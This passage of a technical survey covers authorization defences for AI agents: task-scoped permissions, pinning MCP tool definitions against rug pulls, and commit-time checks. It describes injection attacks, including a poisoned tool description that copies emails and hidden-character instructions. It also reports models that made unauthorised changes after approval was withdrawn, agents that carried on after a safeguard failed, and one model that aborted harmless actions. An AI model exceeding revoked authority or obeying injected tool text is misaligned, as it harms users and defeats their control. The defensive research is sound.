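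Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% in a test that accepted every expansion, to represent a user with poor judgement. The solver therefore prevented nothing, and the improvement came from the lists that the model wrote. When a person reviewed the initial list and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so such a user would face few questions, each about something new. Shi and colleagues warn that a user who approves the wrong expansion or describes the task vaguely can still give the agent too much power.

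PAuth goes further and treats the wording of the task as the approval. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, designed it to replace OAuth, the standard by which websites let outside programs act on a user's account. An OAuth permission covers a kind of operation, such as making transfers, without fixing the amount or the recipient. With PAuth, the user might submit the task "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". Chase's server has a language model translate the task into code, from which it works out the one transfer it should expect: a payment to Citi of

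Citi balance / 4.

Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $101 or pay someone else, Chase asks the user. The agent keeps no permissions after the task is finished.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, and it stopped all 634 calls that the tasks did not authorize, for example because the amount was wrong or the agent had skipped a condition. As originally worded, 71 of the tasks ran without a question to the user. The other 29 left out details. One, for example, asked the agent to add a colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack. After the researchers reworded these tasks to supply the missing details, all 100 ran without a question. Real users seldom write so precisely. Sharma and colleagues expect agents to fill in the details before submitting a task, but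 PAuth then relies on the user to check the agent's version carefully.

Zhang and colleagues also tested parts of both approaches against old approvals. Progent reduced attack success to at most 0.9% for the four affected models, and PAuth reduced it to zero for all six. For Progent, they kept the list written at the start of the task and left out later changes. For PAuth, they kept only the rule that permissions must come from the current task. The harmful action in AgentDojo always lies outside the current task, so this rule was bound to block it, and the zero is little evidence of how PAuth would handle ambiguous tasks.

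Under PAuth's rule, approvals don't carry over from one task to the next. Zhang and colleagues object that an agent would need fresh approval to repeat legitimate actions in later tasks, which standing approvals are meant to avoid. This overstates the problem for a user who types a clear request each time, because the request is itself the approval and no extra prompt appears. The objection is stronger for agents that run on a schedule with nobody present, and for coding, where a request such as "fix the failing test" doesn't specify which commands the agent will need.

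A permission can also end before the task does. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested Portico, a system that withdraws a grant when the step that needed it is complete. Portico refused all ten later attempts to use withdrawn grants, while an otherwise matching system that kept the grants allowed all ten.

### Grants that record more of the situation

A program can offer limited permissions as a middle option between a permanent grant and none at all. Conleash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, lets users set boundaries such as "only send emails to @acme.com addresses". The 16 participants in its study chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often as people do with the ordinary prompts used for comparison. This suggests that many users click "Always Allow" because the program offers nothing better. But a rule that is reasonable when the user writes it may not suit later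 work, a problem that *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites from an earlier review of permission systems.

Zhang and colleagues propose that a saved approval should also record the facts that determined what the action would do. If one of those facts changed, the program would show the user the change and ask for approval again. For `python3 runner.py`, the record might include the contents of the script, the program that the name `python3` refers to, the imported libraries and the project folder. In the 55 live cases, any of these could change while the text of the command stayed the same.

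Such a record would also pick up harmless changes, as hashes of web pages do. A developer who edits a test script twenty times a day would have to approve it after each edit. Zhang and colleagues leave open which facts a program needs to record, and the answer probably differs between a script that its owner is still writing and one that hasn't changed in a year.

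## Tools that change after they are approved

A saved approval for an MCP tool usually refers to the tool by name, but the tool's provider controls what runs under that name. In a rug pull, a user approves a tool and its provider later makes it harmful without asking for consent again. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that a user allows to access the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider updates the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads the matching files. The tool's name and version number stay the same, so the user sees no new prompt. If the tool was harmless when the user approved it, this is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw with weeks between the check and the use.

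### What the provider can change

The client receives a tool's name, description and schema (the formal definition of its inputs) every time it fetches the tool list, so it can compare them with the versions the user approved.

If the server runs on the provider's computers, the client can't see its code, only the requests it sends and the results it gets back. If the server is a package installed on the user's computer, a program could inspect the package's files, but the MCP tool list gives no way to verify them.

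The server behind a name can also change. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), points out that the protocol doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, so clients trust a server based on its web address or local path. A client can detect a new address in its own settings, but it can't easily tell when somebody else has taken control of the old one, as can happen when a domain expires.

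In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the public MCP registry, where clients look up servers by name. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. A move presumably affects only clients that look up the address again, since a client that saved the old address would keep using it.

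### Two cases from 2025

CVE-2025-54136 was a flaw in the code editor Cursor. A project's settings file can list MCP servers, each with a name and the command that starts it. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry once and kept the approval when the command changed. An attacker with write access to a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for colleagues to approve it, and then replace the command. Researchers at Check Point demonstrated that Cursor would run the new command without asking. They were not reporting an attack found in use. Cursor now asks again when an entry changes, which works because the changed text is on the user's own computer.

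The publicly available package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service, but Postmark had not published it. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that after a series of ordinary releases, version 1.0.16 added malicious code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The publisher could do this without changing the tool's name, description or inputs. Koi estimated from download numbers that about 300 organisations were affected.

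### How a description works without a call

Because the prompt includes the definitions of all available tools, a change to one tool's description can influence the model even if it never calls that tool. Shen and colleagues add that a tool's schema can contain descriptions of individual inputs, which the model also reads.

Suppose an agent has an email tool from the user's employer and a weather tool from a stranger. The stranger edits the weather tool's description to include a false company policy that every email must be copied to a certain address. When the user asks the agent to write to a colleague, the model reads both descriptions, calls only the email tool, and adds the extra recipient. The weather server receives no request, so forbidding calls to the weather tool would not help. The user might notice the extra address if the program shows the email's recipients and asks for approval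 before sending. Shen and colleagues cite working demonstrations of this kind of cross-tool injection.

Kraishan searched the descriptions of published tools for hidden instructions and found none among 14,353 servers, which puts the true share of affected servers below 0.027% at 95% confidence. However, the search covered only tool definitions recovered from source code, and these came from 4,238 repositories. Counting only those raises the upper limit to about 0.09%. The search also looked for known patterns in code on GitHub, but a server that has turned malicious can send clients a description that never appeared there. The result suggests that crude attacks were rare in published code, but it is weaker evidence about rug pulls.

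### What clients do when the tool list changes

In the 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification, a server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients when its tool list changes (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). Clients choose whether to receive these notices, and a server must not send kinds a client hasn't requested (Model Context Protocol, *Subscriptions*, 2026). The notice doesn't describe the change, so the client has to fetch the list again to see what changed.

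Neither page requires the client to ask the user again. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that the notice is meant to tell the client its copy is out of date, not to renew consent. A malicious provider can also send no notice and wait for the client's next fetch. That fetch may come soon, because Model Context Protocol's official Python library gives lists a default lifetime of zero, according to the *Caching hints* page of its documentation.

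Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, surveyed eight products on 30 September 2026 to see which ones prompt users for approval again when an approved tool starts accepting more inputs. For the products they could run, they built a server whose file-reading tool changed mid-session. The new version was no longer restricted to one folder and accepted a web address as an added input, but it kept the old name and description.

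| Product | Evidence | Response to the wider inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript and Python libraries (two products) | Tests and source code | Use the new definition without comparing it |
| Vercel AI SDK, a library for building agents | Tests and source code | The same by default; an optional check reports any change |
| VS Code | Source code | Keeps approvals, which depend on the tool's name |
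| Claude Code | Documentation | Fetches the new list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Documentation | Could not be determined |
| mcp-scan 0.4.2, a security scanner | Tests and source code | No warning, because it compares only descriptions |

None of the six products whose behaviour the survey could determine asked the user to approve the wider tool. However, three of the eight products surveyed are libraries, and a developer who uses one could add such a prompt. The survey did not run any of the four applications that people use directly, so the evidence about those comes from VS Code's source code and Claude Code's documentation. Cursor's fix for CVE-2025-54136 doesn't show whether Cursor asks for approval when a tool changes, because a server can change its tools while the command that starts it stays the same.

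These results also go out of date quickly. mcp-scan used to detect changed descriptions, but its developers removed that feature in version 0.4.6. In a thread called *MCP* on Cursor's forum, users report that the editor doesn't act on change notices during a session. If so, an open session may keep the old definitions, but we can't tell from these reports what happens when Cursor next loads the tool list.

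A client that keeps an old approval may still ask the user before individual calls, unless the user has turned those prompts off. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) explains that a server can also request confirmation through the client. This can protect users from a model's mistakes if the server is honest, but in a rug pull the attacker controls the server and can leave out the request.

### Pinning a definition

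Pinning means storing a fingerprint of what the user approved and refusing anything that doesn't match. Suppose the user approves a tool with the description "Sends the weekly report to the team", and the provider later adds "and attaches the customer list". A client that pins definitions would handle the change like this:

1. When the user approves the tool, the client puts the whole definition into a standard format and computes a cryptographic hash of it.
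2. Each time the client fetches the tool list, it computes the hash again.
3. If the hashes match, the approval stands. If they differ, the client withholds the tool from the model, shows the user the old and new text, and asks for approval.

The client must compare the hashes before it adds the new description to the prompt. If it waits until the model calls the tool, the description may already have influenced other calls.

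The hash also has to cover every part of the tool's definition that matters. The scanner mcp-scan hashed only the description, so it missed the wider inputs in Ameur and colleagues' test. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a security toolkit specification, calls for hashing both the description and the schema. A client that uses a tool's annotations to decide when to prompt the user should hash those too, because a provider could relabel a destructive tool as harmless.

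Showing the user the new text may not be enough. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment* deals with instructions written in characters that the model reads but the user can't see on the approval screen. The hash would still change, but the two versions could look identical to the user.

### Signed versions and ETDI

In June 2025, Bhatt and colleagues proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an extension to MCP that adds signatures and version numbers. The provider signs each definition with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. What happens to the altered report tool depends on who changed it and how:

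- If an attacker has taken over the server but doesn't have the private key, the signature no longer matches the text. The client rejects the tool without asking the user.
- If the provider signs the new text but keeps the old version number, the signature is valid. The client compares the hash with the one it stored at approval, finds a difference, and asks the user again.
- If the provider signs the text as a new version, the client asks the user to approve that version. If the user agrees, it stores the new version number, hash and permissions.
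- If the server offers an older version than the approved one, ETDI leaves the client to decide whether to allow it, warn the user or block it. Blocking is the safer choice, because an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

Unlike a hash alone, a signature gives evidence of who made a change, but not of whether the change is safe. The attacker in a rug pull is often the provider, who can sign a harmful version as easily as a harmless one. For example, signing would not have stopped postmark-mcp if the publisher had signed version 1.0.16 like the releases before it.

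ETDI also has trouble detecting the change in the wallpaper tool that Bhatt and colleagues use to explain the attack. The provider changes only the tool's code, so the definition and its hash stay the same. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the responses it returns. But a tool can start uploading documents without changing those requests or responses, so the contract's hash would match too. A sandbox that kept the tool away from the user's documents would stop this attack even if nobody noticed the new code.

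Ameur and colleagues confirmed this limit in a staged test. When a server changed its behaviour without changing its schema, the attack succeeded under every rule they tried, including pinning. A client can hash the code of a package installed on the user's computer, but not code that runs on a remote server. Kraishan recommends that clients hash installed packages and pin the host of each remote server. A client that accepted only an approved earlier release of postmark-mcp would not have run version 1.0.16.

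### How often tools change

Kraishan found that 51.1% of servers with several versions had changed what they advertise in the registry, and that 40.6% had done so at least once without changing an identifier. Most of these silent changes appear to be rewritten descriptions, which 36.4% of the servers had. But these descriptions cover whole servers, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions.

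At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation is out of date the same day, but this overstates the problem, because a developer may correct a new listing several times before anyone installs the server.

To measure how tools change, Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 packages published between January 2025 and September 2026, requested each release's tool list, and compared successive releases. A client that pinned the whole definition would have asked for approval again 2,004 times, 807 of them because only a description or title had changed.

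The official example servers would have caused about one prompt for every three updates, and the popular third-party servers about eight prompts per update. These figures count each tool separately, so a client could reduce the number of prompts by showing all the changes in an update together. In one package, for example, 37 tools gained the same two inputs. But a user may approve a long list of changes without reading it.

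### Asking only when a tool can do more

Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when an update could give the agent more power. Let S be the approved schema, S′ the new one, and [S] the set of inputs that S accepts. Developers call an update backward compatible if

[S] ⊆ [S′],

meaning that every old call still works. A tool can pass this test and still become more dangerous. Version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on a computer, accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also lets the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still works, but a rule the user wrote for commands in one shell may not be safe in another.

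Their rule, SchemaCaps, reverses the comparison and requires

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S],

where K is the set of inputs that affect what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs, and π_K picks out the values those inputs can take. The choice of shell fails this test because the old version had no such input. By default, SchemaCaps treats every input as belonging to K, so a provider can't avoid a prompt by giving a dangerous input a harmless name. It also asks when it can't work out whether the condition holds.

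| Rule | When it asks again | Prompts for existing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | Anything in the definition changes | 2,004 |
| Pin the schema | The accepted inputs change in any way | 1,197 |
| SchemaCaps | The tool may accept new values | 645 |
| Backward compatibility | An old call might stop working | 617 |

SchemaCaps triggers a prompt for all 412 compatible updates that widened some input, while producing nearly the same total number of prompts as the compatibility rule. Many of these updates were probably harmless. When the researchers judged individual inputs by hand, they found at least 76 compatible changes that added or widened an input affecting a tool's target, destination or way of running. Most of the changes their automatic labeller had flagged as this serious came from two packages, so the total is weak evidence about MCP servers in general.

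An earlier version of SchemaCaps silently accepted 27 of 330 artificial changes that gave a tool more power. After repairs, it caught all 330, and all 333 in a second set, though the same program generated both sets. It also flagged 46% of the changes in the first set that added no power.

SchemaCaps avoids many prompts by ignoring descriptions, so it would not catch the altered weather tool. A client could use SchemaCaps for inputs and pin the descriptions separately. On the same releases, that would cause roughly 1,450 to 2,000 prompts, depending on how many of the schema changes SchemaCaps accepts also included a new description.

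## Checking again at the moment of action

A client can compare a tool's definition with the approved version and still act without approval, because the user may withdraw it between the comparison and the action. The same gap exists whenever a program makes a check some time before it acts. For Unix files, the lasting remedy was to have the kernel check permission as it opened the file. In July 2026, Santos-Grueiro proposed an equivalent for agents, called commit-time authorization. The service that makes a change permanent, such as a company's support-ticket database, checks the permission and the facts it depends on in the same operation that makes the change.

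That operation is the commit point, the last moment when a system can still stop an action from taking effect. Two of the agent programs that Santos-Grueiro examined, LangChain (a library for building agents) and OpenHands (an open-source coding agent), make their last check earlier. They carry out a pending action once the user has confirmed it, without rereading the approval or whatever the action affects. Two other tools each cover part of the problem. OpenAI's library for agents looks up the decision when the action runs and compares the arguments, and Claude Code's documentation describes checking again where a path leads when the program opens a file.

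### Five conditions

Under commit-time authorization, a change may go ahead only if at least one approval meets every condition that the policy for that kind of change requires. There are five possible conditions:

| Condition | Meaning | Example for a support ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Somebody gave the approval and has not withdrawn it | The manager's approval is still in force |
| Current premises | The facts it relied on still hold | The ticket is still at the version the manager saw |
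| Finished dependencies | The steps that had to come first are complete | A required review has ended |
| Exact match | The approval names this very action | The ticket, the operation and the new text are the approved ones |
| Permitted path | The line of work that produced the request may still act | Nobody has cancelled the sub-agent that sent it |

Every policy must require the first and the fourth. Whether it requires the others depends on the action. For example, Santos-Grueiro's policy for publishing code to a Git repository required a live grant, an unchanged target and an exact match.

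The check has two stages. A program called CommitGate first searches the approvals that the agent presents for one that meets all the conditions. It can reject a request early if none qualifies and report what is missing, but the result of this stage is provisional. The service then repeats the selection while holding a lock on its own records, and writes the change before releasing the lock.

The second stage matters most. Santos-Grueiro ran 12 unauthorised actions against three small test systems. An ordinary recheck of the affected record just before the write stopped three of them and let nine through, including all three in which something changed after the recheck. The check under a lock stopped all 12. Both methods let through the 12 authorised actions. (The browser validator that Jiang and colleagues tested is an ordinary recheck in this sense.)

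### Why the conditions must come from one approval

Suppose an agent wants to make a change to a ticket, and the following happens first:

1. A manager gives approval 3 for the change while the ticket is at version 7.
2. A colleague edits the ticket, which moves to version 8.
3. The manager gives approval 4 for the same change at version 8.
4. The manager revokes approval 4. Nobody revokes approval 3.

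A program that tests each condition separately finds nothing wrong. Approval 3 meets the requirement for a live grant, approval 4 names the current ticket version (version 8), and both match the action because they were for the same change. Yet no approval covers the change, because approval 3 applied to a version that no longer exists and approval 4 is no longer in force.

Let G₃ and G₄ mean that approvals 3 and 4 are in force, and P₃ and P₄ that the ticket is still at the version each one names. Testing the conditions separately amounts to

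(G₃ ∨ G₄) ∧ (P₃ ∨ P₄),

whereas commit-time authorization requires

(G₃ ∧ P₃) ∨ (G₄ ∧ P₄).

Here G₃ and P₄ are true, and G₄ and P₃ are false, so the first expression is true and the second is false. Santos-Grueiro calls the mixture pooled evidence. To prevent it, each approval gets its own identifier, which every piece of evidence for that approval carries. When Santos-Grueiro removed the identifier comparison from a LangChain test, the program made the unauthorised change.

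If the manager had left approval 4 in force, the change should go through, because approval 4 would meet every condition by itself. A service that checked only the approval the agent attached could wrongly refuse the change. CommitGate therefore considers all the available approvals but never combines them.

Pooled evidence occurred only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, and none of the 17 vendor advisories involves it. A designer could easily make this mistake, but nobody has yet shown an attacker exploiting it.

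### When different services hold the facts

A lock works if one service holds both the ticket and the approvals. But companies often keep approvals in a separate system, where somebody can revoke one while the ticket is locked. The ticket service could query the approval service just before writing, but the answer can go out of date in between.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, in which the approval service checks that the approval is valid and issues a pass for one exact change. The pass contains the approval's identity, the change, the ticket version, an expiry time and a unique number. The ticket service accepts the pass only for that change and records its number as used in the same transaction as the write, so nobody can use the pass twice.

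In 300 runs with separate ticket and approval services, the ticket stayed the same and only the approval changed:

| Protection | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after an early check had passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
| Write only if the ticket's version is unchanged | Change applied | Change applied |
| Recheck both services without a lock | Refused | Change applied |
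| Reservation | Refused | Refused |

In the last case, the approval service refused to issue the pass, because the withdrawal came first. A withdrawal that comes after the pass is a different matter. If the approval service issues a pass at time 10 that expires at time 12, and the manager revokes the approval at time 11, the agent can still use the pass until time 12. If the pass lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the ticket service can accept it no later than

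τ + 2ε

after issue. With a one-second pass and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 1.002 seconds. So the window does not disappear, but the designer chooses its length and an attacker can't stretch it, unlike the windows in the Unix attacks.

Very short passes can expire before a request finishes. When 16 workers shared one client program, the typical delay between issue and use was 342 milliseconds, and almost no request finished within a 100-millisecond limit. With a separate client program for each worker, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and roughly 96% of requests finished in time. A service that must stop an action as soon as somebody revokes permission needs passes that it can cancel, or a commit that both services carry out together.

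### Whether models notice a withdrawn approval

An attentive agent might make some of this unnecessary by checking for itself before it acts. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks with local services. The instructions told each agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner of the record withdrew the approval or changed a fact behind it, in two different ways for each task. The agent got no signal, had a tool for looking up the current status, or received a factual notice along with the result of its preparation. The table gives the runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change:

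| Model | No signal | Status it could look up | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 17 of 27 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's interface refused many of its runs as possible cyber misuse.)

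The first column overstates how careless the models were. In 22 of the 36 cases, none of the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task would have failed. The other 14 are a fairer test because the agent could have discovered the change by rereading the record. Gemma still made an unauthorised change in 13 of them, Qwen in 11, Sonnet in 9 and GPT in 8. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 that it answered.

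A status tool helps only an agent that uses it. GPT looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12 and Qwen in none. Notices worked much better. In 12 of Qwen's 15 remaining failures, it had sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it, so most of them weren't really disobedience. Neither notices nor a more careful model can help when an owner revokes an approval after the agent's last chance to read anything.

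Making models more cautious can also stop them from taking harmless actions. In a separate test, the model saw a flag that a record was invalid and could only commit or abort. GPT committed 4 of 215 flagged actions, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones, saying it wanted to check again, which the test did not allow.

Ordinary measures of success can hide these failures. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark and revoked it just before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the change anyway in all 12 runs, and the benchmark's official scorer gave every run full marks because it checks only the final contents of the database.

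### A coding agent that loses its approval

In the longer OpenHands test, each agent had to fix an old bug in the Python library Requests, run the tests, and publish the result to production. After the agent read the production approval, the owner revoked it without notice. Under the release instructions, the agent could check the status with a specified command and had to publish to a separately approved staging area if it lost permission for production.

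In one version of the test, the release service checked only that the target had not changed. GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs despite the revocation. When the service also checked the approval in the same transaction as the publication, none of their publications with revoked approval went through, and all 12 with valid approval did. Qwen and Gemma seldom got as far as publishing, even when nothing had changed, so their runs provide little evidence.

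The design guaranteed the contrast between 12 and 0, since one service checked the approval and the other didn't, but it didn't determine what the agents would do after a refusal. In 11 of the 12 runs they published to staging as instructed, and in the other they stopped. No agent had checked the status before its first attempt. The code passed its tests every time, including when it was published without authorisation.

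### What the check costs and what the proofs assume

CommitGate's first check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program that examined the same evidence under the same policy. This difference is the time added by CommitGate's way of packaging evidence, not the total time spent checking. The whole sequence of check, reservation and write typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which would hardly slow an agent whose model takes a second to choose each action.

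Rechecking adds more overhead when workers compete for the same record. When 16 workers tried to change one record at once, exactly one succeeded each time, because its write moved the record to a new version and voided the other 15 workers' approvals. This is safe, but those 15 must then get new approvals or give up.

Santos-Grueiro also proved the main safety properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Each change in the record is guaranteed to have had a complete and current approval when it took effect, provided that every write goes through the service, the service checks and writes in one indivisible step, and the policy lists every relevant fact. The guarantee no longer holds if a tool can write to the database by another route. The result about pooled evidence also requires honest issuers and identifiers that nobody reuses. The proofs don't cover whether the Python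 programs match the mathematical model or recover correctly from a crash.

In the one outside test of the method, the designer of a competing system rebuilt it and reported that 44.5% of commits were invalid, according to Santos-Grueiro. Santos-Grueiro objects that the rebuilt version used a different policy and final service, and that some of the attacks concerned properties the method doesn't claim to protect. Both sides have a system to promote, so a neutral replication would be stronger evidence than either account.

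### Permissions that change while an agent recovers from a failure

Agents often change their plans when a step fails, and the new plan can rely on an old permission. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a system built for this situation. When an agent proposes a new sequence of steps, ARGUS tries it on a copy of the files and issues a single-use plan number if the sequence keeps every required protection. It then checks the protections again before each real step.

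The researchers compared a static version, which rechecked files and payment details but treated the permission as fixed for the session, with a live version that also rechecked the permission before every sensitive step. They changed the permission in seven ways, including revocation, expiry and a new policy, across file edits, uploads, database queries and payments. The live version rejected all 112 operations that relied on outdated authority, while the static version rejected none. The live version also completed all 32 legitimate recoveries, half of them after refreshing outdated evidence about a file or record.

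Scripts, not models, chose the steps in these tests, and the static version had no rule that could have detected the changes. The results of 0 and 112 therefore confirm that the code works as designed, but they don't estimate how often agents encounter such changes. The comparison still matters in practice because a static version strict enough to detect a payment fee rising from 20 to 21 missed the withdrawal of the permission to pay.

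Portico, the system from *Lingering Authority*, ends each grant with the step that needed it, so less authority is left to go stale. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one source file and then needs a second file. Portico issues a handle, a reference that works only for the second file and only under that grant. The handle stops working when the tests pass. The signal that they passed has to come from the program that ran them, so a model can't keep or end its access by reporting that it has finished.

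In six scripted cases, an old handle never led to a forbidden write under Portico, but always did in a version that left the grants in place. But in a supplementary test on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with Portico, compared with all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. This was partly because Portico sometimes closed access too early and the agent did not request it again.

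Portico also needs a check at the moment of action. If the grant closes after Portico has permitted a call, the call will still go ahead unless something checks the handle again immediately before the call takes effect. The tests processed one request at a time, so this race could not occur.

### False records and missing facts

Checking a record again does not help if the record itself is false. Santos-Grueiro tested this by having the component that looks up the current state wrongly report that everything was up to date. The early check passed in all three test systems, and every change they then applied was unauthorised.

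Signatures partly address this objection. If the owner of each fact signs statements about it, an attacker can't insert a forged approval and has to compromise the owner's own records instead. The locked checks did refuse forged approvals. But a signed statement can still be false. If a user confirmed a fraudulent supplier's bank account last month, the account will pass every recheck, and a record of where the number came from would be more useful than another check.

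A recheck also covers only the facts on its list. By Santos-Grueiro's own classification, the missing fact in 14 of the 17 advisories concerned the approval's scope or the exact request, so the five conditions would have required it under any policy. In the other three, the policy's author would have had to think to include it: the contents of a script, the program that a command name resolves to, and the real location of a folder. If the author had left out script contents, the original `setup.sh` flaw would have remained even with an atomic check.

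Listing everything doesn't solve the problem either, because it can cause unnecessary refusals. In one LangChain test, the policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so an edit to a field the agent had never used led to 16 refusals. A policy that named only the relevant fields would have avoided them, but someone would have had to choose those fields.

A check at the moment of action can also fail because the credential omits limits the user set. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then gives the agent a general credential for sending mail. The mail service can check this credential just before sending, find it valid, and still deliver the summary to Bob. Either the mail service has to receive the approved recipient and content so it can check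 them, or a component in front of it has to enforce those limits.

Some facts have no authoritative owner. A ticket's version has one, and so does a price, because the seller sets it. An agent could submit a purchase with a maximum of $600 and let the seller's system refuse a higher price. But no database can confirm that a user still prefers window seats or that a colleague is still the right person to ask. The nearest authority on these facts is the person concerned, so the agent can check with that person when a mistake would be serious and otherwise treat the fact as a guess. *Global Coherence* (2026), a study of teams of agents, recommends naming an owner for every constraint that several agents share, which at least makes ownership an explicit decision.

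### When the permission service is unavailable

A service that must confirm each permission can't act when the confirmation doesn't arrive. ARGUS rejected 112 operations, 16 of them because the authorisation service was unavailable, even though the permissions might have been valid. In a real outage, most of the work that such a rule blocked would probably be legitimate. An attacker could also cause the outage. Ma and colleagues give the example of using up a request quota that the attacker shares with the victim's agent.

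Carrying on without the check is worse, and agents sometimes do it. The researchers caused failures in protective services, such as a scanner that must examine a file before it is uploaded. Without enforcement, agents acted unprotected after the failure in 41 of 249 runs. In a larger follow-up, they continued in 68 runs after receiving an authentic report that the protection was missing. With enforcement, this happened in none of 576 runs, though agents left more tasks unfinished.

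Agents could recover much of that work when the refusal also included what was missing and how they could still meet the requirement. During failures, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with this added information. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. This helps only if there is another legitimate way to meet the requirement, such as a second scanner. If a permission has been revoked, the check should prevent the agent from regaining it by another route.

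Reservations offer a limited buffer, because the ticket service can accept a pass without contacting the approval service again. A ten-minute pass would let an agent keep acting through an outage of up to ten minutes, but also for up to ten minutes after a revocation. Santos-Grueiro did not test outages. Expiry also helps when an order to stop can't get through. In their survey, Ding and colleagues credit Deochake and colleagues (2026) with a protocol in which a sub-agent's permission expires automatically within a fixed time after the delegating agent stops running.

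### Effects that nobody can take back

Commit-time authorization suits changes that a service can withhold until the last step. It is less suited to reads and disclosures, which may happen earlier. If an agent sends a customer's file to an outside analysis service and then asks to update the customer's record, the database can refuse the update, but the outside service already has the file. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking access can block future reads, while copies the agent has already stored need separate controls, and nobody can recall information from its recipient. A disclosure takes effect when the data leaves, so the check has to happen before the agent sends it, even if sending it looks like preparation for a later action.

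Timeouts cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent orders a laptop, the shop's reply never arrives, and the manager then revokes the permission. The revocation stops a second attempt, but only the shop can confirm whether the first went through. If the permission is still in force and the agent tries again, reusing the order number lets the shop recognise the repeat. Ordinary programs can do this because they resend the same request. After a timeout, an agent may instead change its plan, for example by splitting the order in two or switching to another tool, and its new request then looks like a new order.

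### Agents that share a permission

Checks at the moment of action can all be correct and still permit too much. Suppose two agents share a budget of 10 and have spent nothing. Each checks that a purchase of 6 is within the limit, and each buys. Together they have spent 12. In symbols, every agent's own spending sᵢ satisfies sᵢ ≤ B, while

s₁ + s₂ > B.

*Global Coherence* proves that independent checks can't protect a shared budget, since no agent sees the total. *Matoi* gives an example in which two refunds each stay within a limit of $100 per refund but together exceed a limit of $100 on the total. Narrower permissions don't help, because two agents can hold the same narrow permission when only one of them may use the last unit (*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, 2026).

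*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes a test in which every purchase stayed within a cap on single purchases and a rate limit. Checks on individual purchases approved all of them, but together the agents exceeded the total tolerance in each of 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. When the system also checked a shared budget, the agents never exceeded it. They used only about half of the tolerance, however, so the rule was rather conservative.

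Some proposed credentials set spending limits that other software has to track. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing permissions from one agent to another, a credential can state that an agent may spend up to 50 cents, but the program that verifies the credential doesn't add up what the agent has already spent.

One remedy is a single ledger that checks the total and reserves the amount in one indivisible step, as a bank must do with the numbers of payment orders. The other is for the owner to divide the budget in advance. If each of the two agents gets 5, together they can't exceed 10 and they don't need to coordinate, but neither can make a purchase of 6, even if the other buys nothing.

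A ledger must also account for requests whose outcome nobody knows. If an agent is allowed to buy one laptop and its order times out, the ledger should keep that laptop reserved until the shop confirms that no sale took place. Releasing the reservation earlier would let a second agent pass every check and buy another laptop.
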